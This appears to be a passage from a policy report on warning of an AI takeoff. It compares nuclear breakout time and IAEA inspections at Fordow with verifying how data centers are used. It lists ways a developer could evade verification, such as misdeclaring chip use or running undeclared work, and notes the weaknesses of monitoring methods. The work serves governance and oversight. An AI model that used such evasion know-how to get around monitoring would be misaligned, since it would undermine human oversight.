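A centrifuge enriches uranium, which means that it raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3–5%, and weapons need about 90%. Breakout time is how long a country would take to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it decided to start now. It doesn't include the further months or years of work on the bomb itself. Roughly:

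breakout time = enrichment work still to do / (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge per day)

A stockpile of partly enriched uranium means less work still to do. More centrifuges, or better ones, get through the work faster.

While Iran was still building its enrichment capacity, the construction gave other countries warning. The United States, Britain and France revealed the underground plant at Fordow in September 2009, more than two years before it began enriching uranium. By April 2015 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, and the White House put its breakout time at two to three months. The nuclear agreement of that year required Iran to remove installed centrifuges, leaving 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium, and to cut its stockpile of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg. The White House expected these limits to lengthen breakout time to at least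 a year.

The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that breakout time had fallen from about 12 months in 2018 to about 12 days. Iran had installed better centrifuges and enriched part of its stockpile to 60%, by which point most of the work toward 90% is done. (These figures predate the Israeli and American attacks on the enrichment sites in June 2025.)

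By then, any useful warning had to come from inspectors. In January 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, made an unannounced visit to Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain. Inspectors found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without declaring it, which a satellite could hardly have seen. Their samples also contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7%, which Iran said was unintended.

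Inspection works only while the inspectors have access. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed them into the main enrichment sites every day. Iran restricted inspections from February 2021 and removed surveillance cameras in June 2022, so the IAEA knew less as breakout time shortened.

### Where the comparison with data centers fails

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts an IAEA framework to checking compliance with rules on AI. This report adds the comparison between breakout time and the delay before a takeoff. Installed chips correspond to centrifuges and better software to the stockpile, because better software reduces the computing still needed.

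The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails in several ways. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, but nobody knows how much compute a takeoff needs. Uranium enriched to 60% has very few civilian uses, so making it gives other countries reason for alarm, whereas a chip running an automated researcher does much the same calculations as one serving a customer. Inspectors can also weigh uranium and swab walls for particles, but a better training method leaves no material to measure. No international inspectorate has the right to enter an AI data center.

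Inspectors may have enough time to notice the acceleration, however. In the worked example by Chan and colleagues, progress takes 17 months to become ten times faster, so even monthly visits would give inspectors many chances to notice. If the same speedup took twelve days, they would have almost none.

### Finding a data center and learning what it does

The case for watching hardware goes back at least to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues. They argued that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, partly because outsiders can detect it and only a few companies can make the chips.

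Satellite records have largely confirmed that outsiders can find big sites. But Baker and colleagues warn of a "large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used", and they treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. Testing the products a company sells isn't enough to determine this use either, because the company can use a model for research without ever releasing it.

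Under their framework, owners would declare their large computing clusters and what they use them for. An owner could cheat in four ways: lie about a declared use, openly declare a use that breaks the rules and hope nobody notices, run undeclared work on a declared cluster, or hide a cluster. The system is about as reliable as its weakest check, because a cheat will choose the easiest route.

In a takeoff that runs on chips already installed, a developer lying about how it uses them would probably matter more than a hidden cluster, although hidden clusters get much of the attention in discussions of secret AI projects. The developer could declare that 100,000 chips are serving customers while some of them run automated researchers.

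Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check:

| Approach | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Signed records of the models, code and data that each chip used | Researchers have often broken such features, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Devices that tap the network | Samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
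| Sensors attached to the machines | Readings such as power use, to compare with the declared work | Several technical problems are unsolved |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Information from agents, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily confirm it |

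The last three could start soon, but the first three need a lot of development, and until then a determined state could probably get around them. After interviewing 18 experts, Baker and colleagues could outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they had identified, but many of the devices don't exist yet.

Undeclared work can be hard to detect with sensors. Inspectors would look for three signs of it: declared jobs that run more slowly than they should, chips that draw more power than those jobs need, and electrical patterns that don't match those jobs. These signs would appear only if the hidden work added to the declared work or differed physically from it. If a developer ran the same model for its own research instead of for customers, total power use might not change.

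Inspectors could also rerun random samples of the declared work on trusted machines. This would show that a given model produced a given text, but not who had asked for it. To distinguish research from customer service, someone would probably have to examine the requests. Baker and colleagues propose examining them with equipment that reveals only whether the work follows the rules, because the requests contain trade secrets and private data.

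The number of chips involved should at least be large enough to check. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips used over several months, and the earlier OpenAI example involved roughly 65,000 H100s. But those were only about 6% of the company's machines, and a change that small could be hard to distinguish from a data center's normal fluctuations.

The boom also makes verification harder. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost $120 billion, and companies have installed many more chips since then. Baker and colleagues also expect violations to get easier as hardware accumulates and algorithms improve. Limiting the production and purchase of AI hardware, much as the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement limited centrifuges, would gain time but would be costly.

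Staff may be the best source of warning for now, but that source also weakens if AI systems do more of the research, because fewer people need to know about it and there are fewer potential whistleblowers.

### Signs from inside a company

Much of the evidence that inspectors would want already exists in a company's own records. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 indicators of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. Some come from tests of AI systems or surveys of staff. The others come from records of working time, computing jobs, spending, errors and permissions. These seem the most relevant to warning:

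| Indicator | Change that could mean more automation | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Division of compute | More goes to running models internally, compared with running them for customers | Demand from customers weakens |
| Compute as a share of research spending | The share rises as machines replace paid labor | Chips become more expensive, or training runs become larger |
| Researchers' time | People spend more time directing and checking AI than doing experiments | The company changes its priorities |
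| Number of researchers | The company needs fewer people | Funding falls or hiring conditions change |
| Compute needed for a given test result | The amount falls faster than before | Larger training runs make some methods more efficient |
| Actions AI may take without approval | AI can start training runs or change important code by itself | Written rules differ from actual practice |

The first of these is the closest equivalent to the changed pipes at Fordow, because it would show existing machines moving to a new use. Comparing internal use with customer use also helps distinguish automation from company growth. Developers already track compute closely to control costs, so collecting the figures should be feasible. Competitors could learn a lot from published figures, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends confidential reports to governments, perhaps released as totals for the whole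 industry.

Many of the indicators lag behind events, since they measure automation that has already happened. They could also miss the most important step. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, its tasks must be done one after another, and AI does its part almost instantly. If AI takes over 90 of those hours, the project becomes at most ten times faster. If it then takes over nine of the remaining ten, the project becomes up to 100 times faster, although the automated share has risen only from 90% to 99%. A government tracking that share would therefore see only a small increase during the largest speedup. Real projects would speed up less than this, because they also have to wait for experiments.

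The number of researchers can mislead in the opposite direction. A company close to full automation might be hiring, because each person who does the few tasks that still need people becomes more valuable.

### What companies publish and what the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish some of these figures voluntarily. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of its research and development work done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% in about half a year. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that Anthropic reports on its contributors' productivity, the resources used and its ability to intervene in what its AI agents do.

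OpenAI says AI agents are involved in training, evaluating and securing its future models. Its most useful figure for monitoring is the 100-fold rise, over six months, in the share of research compute that runs coding systems internally. This figure is hard to interpret without the starting share, which must have been 1% or less. The share could have grown from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

It is also unclear what anyone should do when one of these indicators gets high. *Comprehension Audits* points out that Anthropic has not proposed a level at which it would limit automation. Anthropic's safety policy does define a threshold for dramatically faster progress, which is two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace compressed into one. Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet that threshold. This was a much more direct warning than anything visible at its data centers, and outsiders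 got it because Anthropic wanted to sell shares.

The law fills few of the gaps. Chan and colleagues reviewed existing reporting rules, including California's law on frontier AI, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They found that the rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify which indicators to report. California, for instance, requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but a developer could do this without disclosing how much of its research is automated.

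Chan and colleagues want governments to consider standardized reports to officials and independent auditors. The reports could cover AI's share of research contributions and the pace of improvement in algorithms, to help detect the start of an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues also suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some companies, as American regulators already do at nuclear power stations and banks. METR's review of Anthropic was a partial precedent, but the company had agreed to it and controlled what became public.

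The 17-month example gives a rough idea of how much warning regular reports could provide. In it, the pace of progress doubles after about nine and a half months. If companies report every quarter and need a month to prepare the figures, a government would learn of the doubling one to four months after it happened. That would leave three and a half to six and a half months before progress reached ten times its starting pace. With annual reports, the government might not learn of the doubling until after progress had passed that point.

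That calculation generously assumes that the government can recognize a doubling, even though existing estimates of software progress differ by almost as much. Chan and colleagues also admit that nobody has defined an intelligence explosion precisely enough to measure one.

### Why measured acceleration cannot settle the matter

Better measurements would still leave a problem that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains with a simple model. Let A be the capability of AI, and suppose that its rate of improvement depends only on its current level:

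dA/dt = f(A)

The time needed for each small gain is the size of the gain divided by the rate of improvement at that level. Adding up these times, from the starting level A₀ to infinity, gives:

t* = ∫ 1/f(A) dA, from A₀ to ∞

In the model, capability rises without limit before a fixed date if the total is finite, but not if it is infinite, however fast progress becomes. Ord uses this distinction to separate the most explosive growth from growth that is merely very fast. He doesn't expect real capability to become infinite.

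The total depends on f at every level above the starting point, including levels no AI has reached. A company can measure f only over the range it has passed through. Two processes could have identical records for three doublings and then diverge because only one runs short of experiments. A process that seems to be slowing could also recover if someone discovers a better method. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the shape of f, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way.

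Rising growth rates do not settle the question either. If capability, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is faster than any ordinary exponential but finite at every date, whereas many economic models would imply from the same three months that A will become infinite at a fixed date.

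This counts against treating an estimate of r, the returns to research effort, as an alarm. Ord still accepts the estimate as limited evidence for an explosion if it falls on the accelerating side of the threshold, and against one if it falls on the other side. Near the threshold, small differences in r change the result completely, and measurements of AI capability are too rough to detect them.

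Ord's argument applies more to predicting an acceleration than to detecting one. If AI research is already running ten times faster than before, a company should be able to tell. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even without further acceleration, but by then much of the warning time has gone. The measurements are weakest at the earlier stage, when a government would want to know whether a modest acceleration will continue.

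Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation time, the time it takes to complete one round of the loop in which AI helps build better AI. A round can take seconds when an AI rewrites the software around itself, months when it helps train a new model, and decades when it helps invent new chip-making machines. In his model, growth cannot become vertical unless this time shrinks rapidly toward zero. A sharp fall in the time needed to develop each new model could therefore be a warning sign of a takeoff, but it would not prove one, because a developer with many more chips can also finish a training run of a given size sooner.

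### Hardware signs that might still help

Ordinary demand can explain a new data center, but it might not explain some other signs from hardware.

The most obvious warning would be a hardware order far above the trend, but it would have to be very large. The biggest spenders raised their 2026 forecasts by tens of billions of dollars during the year, for commercial reasons as far as outsiders can tell. One developer's purchases are also hard to detect in global totals. If OpenAI had suddenly doubled its compute at the end of 2025, the world's working stock would have grown by 10–15%, and Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales are too uncertain to have revealed the change. The tenfold expansion of chip production that Greenblatt and Mallen discuss would be unmistakable, but a software-driven takeoff might never need it.

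New chip factories are easy to see and slow to build, so they would give good notice of a takeoff that had to wait for them. But a leading-edge factory takes about three times as long to build as the 17-month example lasts, and a new one may be only a response to ordinary demand.

Sudden changes in how companies use their machines look more promising. Suppose a developer with plenty of paying customers starts turning them away, rents extra machines at a high price and cancels leases it has granted to others. Each step costs it money, so it must expect something valuable in return. Customers and landlords would notice quickly, even without access to the company's records.

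The same steps can have ordinary causes. Anthropic took steps like the first two in 2026 and told investors it did so because demand had outgrown its compute. An observer who treated these as two separate signs would be counting one shortage twice. Two signs that are each three times as likely before a takeoff as otherwise would together raise a 5% probability to about 32%, the same as the single good sign in the earlier example, but only if they are independent.

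A more telling sign might be that a developer limits customers' use while its supply of compute is growing faster than their demand, and announces no large training run that would explain the limits. But the absence of this sign would be little comfort, because a developer that needed only 6% of its machines for automated researchers could take them from experiments without any customer noticing.

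### Whether the boom is itself a warning

One could argue that AI companies have already given ample warning of a takeoff, and that anyone surprised by one will have ignored it. The companies are publicly spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and say openly that they want to automate their research. Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, call for urgent preparation.

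The reply is right about one kind of warning. Intelligence analysts distinguish strategic warning, that a danger is possible and worth preparing for, from tactical warning, that it is starting. The Japanese army in Manchuria in 1945 had strategic warning but no tactical warning. Anyone who knew that Iran's breakout time was 12 days but had no inspector at Fordow was in the same position.

The boom gives strategic warning because it shows what developers could do if their software became good enough. It gives very little indication of when that will happen, and forecasts range from 2027 to mid-century. Building a campus for a takeoff would once have given some tactical warning too, if a developer had needed to build one, but early construction removes that warning.

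The two kinds of warning justify different responses. Strategic warning is enough for a government to require reports, train auditors, fund verification research and agree with data-center operators on how to pause particular work. These measures are fairly cheap, and most would be useful even if no takeoff came for 20 years. A halt to automated research would cost far more, and a government that ordered one too early might find it hard to order another, so it would first want evidence that a takeoff was starting.

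Public spending on AI could even make that evidence harder to act on. A government that has heard for years that a takeoff is possible may treat the first real sign of one as just another warning, as American officials did with signs of an attack before the Korean War.

Strategic warning is therefore useful mainly as a reason to arrange tactical warning in advance, which takes time. Negotiators needed about 20 months to get from the interim deal with Iran in November 2013 to the agreement of July 2015, even though the IAEA already had inspectors in the country. In the 17-month example, governments that began negotiating access to data centers on the first day and moved at the same speed would still be negotiating when AI progress had become ten times faster.
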